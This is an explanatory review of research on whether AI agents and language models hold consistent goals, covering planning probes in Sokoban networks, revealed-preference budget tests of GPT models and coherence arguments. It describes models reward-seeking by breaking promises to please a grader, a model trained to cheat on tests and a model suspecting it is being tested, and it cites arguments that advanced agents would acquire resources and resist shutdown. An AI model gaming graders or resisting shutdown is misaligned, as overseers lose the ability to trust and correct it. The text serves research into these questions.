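A network's choices may fit a goal without showing whether the network plans how to reach it. Researchers have looked for plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. Their main tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity to predict, for example, the player's next moves.

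*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a representation that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and also influences them. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it time to compute, and training rewards this. A measure of suboptimal moves would count the circling as a mistake. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plan from particular parts of the network without a probe. Showing the network the first position ten times before it moves raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

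Consistency tests can't show that an agent plans, because a worm or a one-line program can pass GARP without any plan. Finding a plan in a Sokoban network doesn't establish that the network would rank outcomes consistently if it had to trade one for another, because Sokoban has only one goal.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grid navigation and uses a probe to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many errors may therefore reflect a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a different goal, which the model's choices alone can't show.

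The evidence for this is suggestive at best. With only four possible moves, some agreement would arise by chance. Overall, the true grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed map (about 87% against 82.5%). Editing the model's internal activity changed its behaviour only when the researchers edited every layer at once, so the probe may have found information that the model barely uses.

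The behavioural half of the experiment showed a distraction much like the one in the game with keys and chests. The model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves in that environment were towards the key. When two routes were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time.

### Changing what a model believes

If an automated grader rewards what users want, a model that serves its users behaves exactly like one that serves its grader, so no consistency test on those choices can tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the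 other, the preferences are reversed. They didn't put this information in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

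General suggestibility is an unlikely explanation. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's preference on harmless matters such as quotation marks, but their responses to disagreements between users and developers changed relatively little. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and it comes from a single training run. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

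The method resembles devaluation because both alter how valuable an action appears and test whether behaviour changes in response. But it works only on a model that can form beliefs from documents, and it changes the weights, so the tester is comparing two slightly different agents.

### Contradictions that these probes miss

An agent can do well on most of these probes and still have inconsistent preferences. A network might plan its route to the dispensers, find them wherever they are, and ignore a resource when the display shows that it has become worthless. It could still collect (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1). Its behaviour looks purposeful at either set of prices, and a probe might decode a sensible plan for collecting that bundle. The contradiction appears only when the tester compares choices at different prices.

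The budget test also requires less guesswork about the goal. To use devaluation, the tester has to know which outcome to devalue, and to detect goal misgeneralisation, the tester has to know which features to separate. Langosco and colleagues could separate the coin from the end of the level because they knew that the coin had always been there in training. Someone testing an agent they didn't train may not know which features always occurred together in its training.

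## What have revealed-preference tests of language models found?

Language models, which generate text, are the AI systems to which researchers have applied GARP most directly. The results bear on reinforcement learning because developers usually finish training a language model with a policy-gradient method. Rawat describes the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns from those comparisons to score answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If this training worked perfectly, the probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *s* would be

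$$\pi^*(y\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid s)\,e^{\,r(s,y)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, *r* is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model picks option A over option B 90% of the time, B scores one point higher, and λ is 0.5. The tuned model still picks A 55% of the time. So even if the scores are perfectly consistent, the model's choices partly reflect habits from its earlier training on text, and a test of the finished model can't separate the two.

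### GPT-3.5 and 10,000 budgets

Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong ran the first large test in 2023. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, divide 100 points between two goods under 25 different budgets. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the model and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs for each pair of goods satisfied GARP, while 99.9% of random choosers failed.

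| Goods | People, mean CCEI | GPT-3.5, mean CCEI | GPT-3.5, prices restated | GPT-3.5, list of 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model scored higher than people did on the same tasks, but its scores depended on how the tasks were presented. The original prompts stated how many units one point would buy. When the prompts instead stated how many points one unit cost, the model's scores fell sharply, even though the budgets were the same. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from a list. People's scores dropped too, but by less.

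The utility functions that the researchers fitted to the original choices suggest that GPT-3.5 could have scored highly by applying a simple rule to the exchange rates in the prompt, with no preference about meat or tomatoes. In all four versions, the fitted function weighted the two goods almost equally and raised their quantities to a power between 0.47 and 0.52. The powers fitted to people's choices ranged from 0.33 to 0.98. The model's function is therefore close to √*a* + √*b* whether the goods are food or money. The agent that bought (8, 2) and (2, 8) maximised the same function by dividing its budget in proportion to how much of each good one unit of money bought.

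The researchers suggest that the model fell back on a 50–50 split when the wording was unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always splits its points equally passes GARP. The model must have switched between ways of answering.

### Newer models and assigned personas

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had mean CCEIs between 0.994 and 1.000, and neither did much worse when choosing from a list. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.953 and 0.994, but their scores fell to between 0.853 and 0.936 when they chose from a list.

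The smaller models did even worse when a single prompt contained all 25 budgets. Qwen's score on the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.739. In the main experiment, the researchers presented the budgets one at a time, with the earlier questions and answers visible, so a model could keep its choices consistent by copying its earlier answers. Starting a new conversation for every budget would prevent this, much as resetting a trained agent's memory does.

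Evidence conflicts on whether giving a model a persona changes how consistent its choices are. *Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) compared GPT with versions told to act as specialists, such as a biotechnology expert or an economist. According to Andrews, these personas substantially reduced compliance with GARP. But Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on the CCEI when they assigned their four models various ages, genders, ethnicities, education levels and occupations. The 2023 test of GPT-3.5 also found no effect from demographic personas. The effect may depend on the model or on how much the prompt says about the role.

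A persona can also change what a model prefers without making it inconsistent. In a separate set of games about sharing, cooperation and risk, Wang and colleagues found that personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 36% of comparisons. Pooling choices made under different personas could therefore produce violations even if the model was consistent under each one.

### Ranking outcomes without prices

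Language models can be asked to rank much more than budget options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a written list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% that would be expected from random answers. Larger models' choices also fitted a single utility function better, which the researchers took as evidence that coherent values emerge with scale.

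Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenged that conclusion. They took 100 of the outcomes and used a language model to write three worse and three better versions of each. They had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. If a model picks a new park over a free concert, for example, it should also pick a better park over the same concert. A model passed the test for a given outcome and alternative if its probability of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. The models could tell which versions were better, ranking pairs correctly 97% of the time.

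Size did not explain the differences. When the models answered without reasoning first, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and 25.3% for the smallest version, Nano. Reasoning raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points, but it lowered another model's rate, GLM-4.5's, from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The 59.5% pass rate is compatible with very few cycles. A model fails if its choice rate falls at any of six steps, and a fall from 90% to 85% doesn't create a cycle, because the model still usually picks the outcome. The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if its choices don't depend on the improvements, just as a network passes GARP if its choices don't depend on prices. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but also the smallest share of comparisons in which its choices clearly tracked the improvements,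 58%.

A version of GLM-4.5 with no training beyond text prediction passed only 10.1% of the time. A steadily rising curve fitted its choice rates better than it fitted those of almost any other model, so its violations were mostly small. The researchers read this model's probabilities directly, which makes tiny dips in the choice rates visible. They had the other models answer at a setting that nearly always produces the same answer to the same prompt, which hides such dips. The difference in pass rates is therefore weak evidence that later training makes models more consistent.

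Results for moral choices are also mixed. Seror's *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) adapts GARP to a moral survey by asking the same questions repeatedly with different sets of permitted answers, which serve as budgets. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of dilemmas that varied in severity and order. In 36 of the 60 cases, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles. The model favoured one principle in each pair at least 90% of the time in only eight cases, six of which involved GPT-5.2.

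Language models' financial choices look more orderly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) required models to choose between portfolios with a single token, the unit of text they generate. Under this setup, a model's choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, so they always fit a single ranking within one menu. Preference cycles across separate menus were possible but rare. It is still unknown whether this holds when models reason at length before choosing.

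### What a written choice can show

A language model's training text probably includes economics textbooks and published experiments, so a model may score high because it is familiar with the test. Harbaugh and colleagues had the same problem with economics graduate students, who picked bundles they knew would pass.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason before answering comply better with the axioms of expected utility. But the prompts for two of the four axioms told the model to maximise its money, so those results show how well a model follows that instruction, not whether it has a consistent preference of its own. Other prompts set no goal, including one that asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it couldn't receive money and that the question might be a test. It concluded that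 it should answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was $30.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's choices. Qwen3-4B stopped gambling when a prompt told it to express mild fear. The order of the options can change an answer too, so Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results. With this method, a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent, although its answers contradict each other. Testers who want to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use should vary the wording and report how much inconsistency this adds.

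In most of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences. Wang and colleagues could offer only hypothetical payments, and leaving the payments out made no substantial difference. Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences, which revealed preference theory was meant to replace as evidence. When they instead asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

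In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared what models say about their goals with what their decisions imply. They asked models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Together, the answers show how a model weighs its errors. If it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm and can't defer, it should diagnose whenever the probability exceeds 20%. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with a fixed weighting of errors, yet all of the models struggled to describe that weighting accurately. Asking a model about its preferences is therefore a poor substitute for observing its choices. However, the choices in this study were written answers about patient records, whereas an agent that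 spends its energy at one dispenser gives up what it could have collected at the other.

### Using the CCEI to train a model

Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI both to evaluate language models and as a penalty during training. A program generates prices and budgets and presents them as a scenario, such as grocery shopping or a retirement portfolio. The model keeps one role throughout and divides each budget, and the program calculates the penalty. Choosing (2, 5) and then (5, 2) in the running example would give a penalty of 0.25, while consistent choices would give no penalty. Andrews calls the method label-free because nobody has to supply correct answers. The program can also describe the same budget in several ways, so that contradictions between descriptions add to the penalty.

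The same approach works for beliefs. Suppose a model gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. At those odds, a bettor can sell the model a bet on each outcome that pays half a unit if it wins. The bettor collects 0.6 in total and pays out 0.5 whether or not it rains, and the penalty is this guaranteed profit of 0.1.

Andrews describes the method but doesn't train a model with it. The nearest precedent is a forecasting network that Aguiar and Kashaev trained on simulated shoppers. They generated each shopper's purchases at random and kept a purchase only if the shopper's whole purchase history still satisfied GARP. But that network predicts people's choices, so its success doesn't show that the penalty would make a model's own choices consistent.

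A model could also reduce the penalty to zero without acquiring a sensible preference, for example by always splitting the money equally. Andrews stresses that a coherent model may still have a terrible objective. One Japanese life was worth about ten American lives in the utility function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices.

Training on the test would also make a high score weaker evidence of consistency elsewhere. Suppose 90% of models with stable preferences and 30% of other models pass the test without the penalty. A pass then triples the odds that a model has stable preferences. If training with the penalty raises those rates to 99% and 90%, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Developers who use the penalty would need a separate test with different goods and wording and, ideally, choices that have consequences.

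### Models that nobody has tested

Rawat warns that results from language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of choice, and recommends treating these results as diagnostics rather than as proof of a stable utility function. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 appear to be the newest models given a full budget test, and stronger models have since replaced both.

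Standard training from human feedback assumes that each answer has a single score and that people prefer answers with higher scores. This can misrepresent a group of people because, as with groups of worms, their majority preferences may form a cycle even when each person is consistent, and no set of scores fits a cycle. Some newer methods drop this assumption and treat training as a game between policies, which allows for cyclic preferences. Rawat also found no study that had run GARP or SARP on models trained this way. Researchers could test whether the training method affects consistency by tuning two copies of the same model, one with each method, and giving both the same budgets.

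## Does passing the test show that an agent has goals?

Anyone who infers a goal from a passed budget test is relying on a chain of inferences:

1. The agent passed a test that a chooser without preferences would probably have failed.
2. Some utility function therefore fits its choices.
3. The agent therefore pursues the bundles that this function ranks highly.
4. It will therefore go on pursuing them in new situations.

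If an agent passes the test, Afriat's theorem guarantees that a utility function fits the choices the agent has made, but not that the agent pursues what the function ranks highly or that the function predicts anything else the agent will do.

How hard the test is to pass also depends on the kind of chooser the tester has in mind. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) found that some random ways of choosing among three alternatives give transitive results fairly often. For example, an agent that tosses a coin for each of the three pairs can produce eight results, only two of which are cycles. They therefore warn that few cycles don't prove that a chooser has fixed preferences and makes occasional mistakes. Testing the agent on more budgets solves this problem for random choosers, but not for choosers that follow a simple rule.

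### Half the budget on each good

The program that spends half its budget on each good never violates GARP, because it always buys the bundle with the largest product of the two quantities that it can afford. With 12 to spend, it buys (6, 3) at prices (1, 2) and (3, 6) at prices (2, 1). But the program only divides half the budget by each price, without comparing bundles or calculating a product.

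No ordinary budget test can refute the claim that the program's goal is a large product and the division is an efficient way to reach it, but a test with a partly filled basket can. Suppose the agent already has six units of the first good, and the tester gives it a budget of 12 at prices (1, 2). An agent with that goal would buy (3, 4.5) and end up with (9, 4.5), a product of 40.5. The program buys (6, 3) as usual and ends up with (12, 3), a product of only 36. A trained network might make the same mistake because its training never included a partly filled basket. Failing to adjust is therefore weaker evidence against the goal than adjusting correctly is for it.

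The problem also arises outside invented programs. The choices of the agent that divides its budget in proportion to reward fit a utility function that favors variety, though its reward does not. Worms may pass the test just by adjusting how they swing their heads.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a stricter standard, under which a system is goal-directed if describing it as a maximiser is a shorter way to predict its behaviour. The half-and-half program is a borderline case on the ordinary budgets, because "spend half on each good" is about as short as "maximise the product". Only the spending rule correctly predicts the program's choices when the basket is partly filled.

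### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has made a more general argument against inferring goals from utility maximisation. Any policy without memory is optimal if the reward is for doing whatever that policy does, and Shah extends this to whole histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Given everything that has happened so far, the creature's next twitch has a utility of 1 and any other action has a utility of 0. If utility can depend on the whole history, every agent maximises some utility function, so we learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it does.

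This argument does not apply to GARP because the tester fixes the goods in advance and utility can depend only on them. Shah's function also depends on prices, which are part of the history. For example, suppose an agent buys whole units and spends its whole budget of 12, first at prices (1, 2) and then at (2, 1). It can choose from seven bundles each time, so there are 49 possible policies. Shah's construction fits all 49, while GARP rejects eight of them, including (2, 5) followed by (5, 2). With more budgets that cross, GARP rejects a much larger share.

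A tester can lose this advantage by redescribing the goods. The choices (2, 5) and (5, 2) become consistent if a unit bought at a high price counts as a different good from a unit bought at a low price. The philosopher John Broome illustrates the same problem with Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, but Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and not when he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences fit a single ranking, from best to worst: staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering.

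Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines the strategy of describing outcomes more finely to remove apparent violations of transitivity. It also discusses Broome's warning that if we may always do this, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity, and the requirement becomes empty. His remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

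That remedy is hard to apply to a neural network, because it isn't clear which preferences would be rational for a network. But a tester can list the goods before seeing any choices, and treat any later change to the list as a new hypothesis that needs new data. If the agent that bought (2, 5) and (5, 2) seems to like expensive things, the tester can predict that it will mostly buy the more expensive good on new budgets. If it does, the agent may well have a goal, although not one that GARP allows for.

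### From the tested choices to new ones

Even if an agent really does maximise a function of its bundle, its choices may not show which one. An agent that bought (8, 2) at prices (1, 2) and (2, 8) at prices (2, 1) could have been maximising either of these functions:

$$\min\{a+2b-12,\ 2a+b-12\} \qquad\qquad \min\{a+2b-12,\ 2a+b-9\}$$

Suppose the tester offers the agent a budget of 10 at prices (1, 1). If the agent maximises the first function, it will buy (5, 5), and if it maximises the second, it will buy (3.5, 6.5). Testing more budgets would narrow the range of predictions, but only for choices between these two goods.

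They would not show what the agent would do if it could change its budget. If the grid with two dispensers also contained a switch that doubled the agent's energy, an agent that wants more of both resources would have a reason to press it. The half-and-half program would have no reason to, though both have a CCEI of 1. For anyone worried about AI systems that acquire resources, this difference matters much more than the score. As with the partly filled basket, a network that has never seen a switch may ignore it only because it hasn't learned what the switch does.

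### Agents that have goals but fail

An agent can also fail a budget test while pursuing a goal very effectively. Suppose the two goods are water and fuel, and the agent needs more water on hot days and more fuel on cold ones. It takes (2, 5) on a cold day when the prices are (1, 2), and (5, 2) on a hot day when they are (2, 1). A tester who ignores the weather will give it a CCEI of 0.75.

Varian showed how to allow for this. If utility also depends on a background variable, the test should compare only choices made at the same value of that variable. The agent's two choices then don't conflict, because it made them at different temperatures. However, the tester has to offer several crossing budgets at each temperature. If the temperature were different for every choice, every agent would pass, and the test would be as empty as transitivity is for Maurice.

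An agent may also have parts with different goals. Suppose a network has two parts that each spend half its energy, one choosing in the same proportions as agent C from the earlier table of averages and the other in the same proportions as agent D. Each part is consistent, but the network as a whole violates GARP with a CCEI of 0.875, just as the average of C and D does.

Conflict between an agent's parts can also be invisible from outside. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but we should expect the second car to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

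### Does inconsistency cost enough to disappear?

Perhaps these failures would be rare among very capable agents, because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, a trader can charge them a penny for each swap around the cycle and leave them with the fruit they started with. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such money pumps to argue that rationality requires following the axioms of expected utility.

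AI safety researchers have used cases like this to predict how advanced agents will behave. According to the *coherence argument*, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Sufficiently advanced agents won't do that, so they will look like expected utility maximisers. Many writers add that such agents will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

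Shah objects to this last addition. The twitching creature also maximises expected utility, so maximisation alone doesn't show that an agent has goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

Grace accepts it too, but replies that what matters is which behaviour is likely. Her example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. An outsider could invent a utility function that favours this sequence of purchases. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs them. Its makers also have a reason to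 fix it, and competitors that waste less may replace it.

Grace also argues that such changes usually make an agent more goal-directed. If an agent sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, the natural correction is to settle on about twelve, and the agent is very unlikely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades instead. Once its choices stop undermining each other, the agent will get more of what it wants.

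This seems right for agents that already want things, although Grace says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. A policy with frozen weights can't make itself more consistent, so the pressure has to come from training or from its developers. The argument is also that goals lead to consistency, whereas a tester has to infer goals from consistency. The half-and-half program was consistent from the start, without any such pressure.

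### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the coherence argument. The theorems cited for it don't establish that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't mention dominated strategies. One of the axioms is *completeness*, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

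An agent may neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. In Thornley's example, someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if a dollar comes with the egg. If they had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made them prefer the egg. One explanation for such gaps, from Mandler's *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025), is that an agent may find several conflicting utility functions reasonable.

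An agent of this kind can easily fail GARP. Suppose it has two utility functions, *a* + 4*b* and 4*a* + *b*, and prefers one bundle to another only if both functions rank it higher. It has no preference between (2, 5) and (5, 2), which score 22 and 13 on the first function and 13 and 22 on the second. Adding a unit of each good to (5, 2) doesn't create a preference, since (6, 3) scores only 18 on the first function. At prices (1, 2) and (2, 1), every bundle that uses up the budget of 12 is acceptable to this agent, because any move along the budget line raises one score and lowers the other. So it may buy (2, 5) at the first prices and (5, 2) at the second, which violates GARP, without acting against its preferences. At more extreme prices, such as (1, 5), the agent buys only the cheaper good, because that maximises both functions.

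Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require preferences to be complete or transitive, only to be free of cycles that contain a strict preference. GARP applies a similar condition to *revealed* preferences, which assume that the agent likes whatever it chose at least as much as every other available option. That assumption fails for an agent with incomplete preferences, which may choose between options it doesn't rank. Ribeiro (2023), in *Comparative Rationality*, likewise lists incomplete preferences among the reasons why people who maximise their preferences may fail economists' tests of rationality.

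Buying (2, 5) and then (5, 2) looks wasteful, because the agent could have bought (6, 3) and then (3, 6) and had two more units of each good in total. Thornley answers that an agent with gaps can protect itself by never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. An agent that followed this policy and turned down (6, 3) on the first budget would refuse (5, 2) on the second. It would take at most four units of the first good there, and its choices would pass GARP except for a possible tie at (4, 4).

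The policy requires a memory. Resetting a network between budgets is normally good practice, but it would erase that memory and stop an agent with gaps in its preferences from coordinating its choices, making it look less consistent than it is. If an agent with a memory fails the test only when the tester resets it, such gaps are one possible explanation.

### Would a capable agent fill the gaps?

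John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents have a reason to get rid of gaps in their preferences. They imagine sharing a pizza and swapping it for another only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both, so John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can get stuck with mushroom if the only way to get pepperoni is to swap for anchovy first.

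The two diners would do better to sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. If one kind of swap comes up more often than the other, they can make the concessions apply only with certain probabilities, chosen so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both of them want. Once they sign, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. They also point out some weaknesses in the argument, which assumes that the diners ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign, and that they agree about which swaps are likely to come up.

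Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that an agent can avoid dominated strategies without filling the gaps in its preferences, as long as it compares whole plans and follows one that no other available plan beats. Petersen proves that a rule of this kind works even when the agent is uncertain about what will happen.

The agent with two utility functions shows what is at stake. Suppose it keeps everything it buys on both budgets of 12.

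| Plan | Total bought | Score on *a* + 4*b* | Score on 4*a* + *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5), then (5, 2) | (7, 7) | 35 | 35 |
| Only the cheaper good each time | (12, 12) | 60 | 60 |
| Only the second good | (0, 18) | 72 | 18 |
| Only the first good | (18, 0) | 18 | 72 |

Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies to the plan in the first row, since the agent could raise both scores from 35 to 60 by maximising their sum. But no plan beats any of the other three on both functions. An agent that follows Petersen's advice can choose any of these three without preferring it to the other two, and each of them passes GARP. However, if the agent tossed a coin between the last two plans, it would average 45 on each function, which is worse than the 60 it could get for certain by maximising the sum. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument still has some force against an agent that chooses at random when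 it has no preference.

A comment on Petersen's post objects that the rule fills all the gaps in the agent's preferences at the first step, since an agent that has picked a plan will then behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the water, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred water beforehand.

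Both sides have a point. The mule's preferences may still be incomplete, but one list of its choices won't show this. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) proves that sequences of trades can distinguish indifference from a missing preference, but one-shot choices can't. Swapping options never leaves an agent worse off if it is indifferent between them, but it may if the preference is missing. Failing a test therefore doesn't always mean that an agent lacks goals. The agents that Thornley and colleagues trained to be neutral about episode length would fail a test that counted time as a good, yet they reliably pursued the best coin within reach.

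### Goals relative to a stated class

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a tennis player who might want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within a certain time. They also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so wandering at random looks the same as trying to get there.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that their measure is always zero for a goal the agent can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this settles the black hole case, because the answer depends on what counts as affecting the outcome. The mouse's moves could lead to different states that have the same utility. But the measure is zero in that case too, because if every move is equally good, the hypothesis that the mouse wants to reach the black hole predicts its moves no better than chance.

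The larger disagreement is partly about what "objective" means. MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness relative to a particular utility function, a class of them, or a set of variables that the goal might concern, so an agent has no single score. For example, someone who suspects that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences can test for goals about those preferences without guessing which ones the recommender favours. Two testers who agree on the class of utility functions and on the model of the environment will get the same score, just as two people who measure speed relative to the ground will get the same speed.

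A GARP result also depends on which goods the tester lists and on the assumption that more is better. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little without this information, but the score isn't arbitrary once the tester supplies it.

The tester still has to justify the choice of class, because a class that is too broad fits every policy and one that is too narrow misses unfamiliar goals. The tester also needs informative situations, such as one where the tennis player must choose between a slow, certain victory and a fast, risky one.
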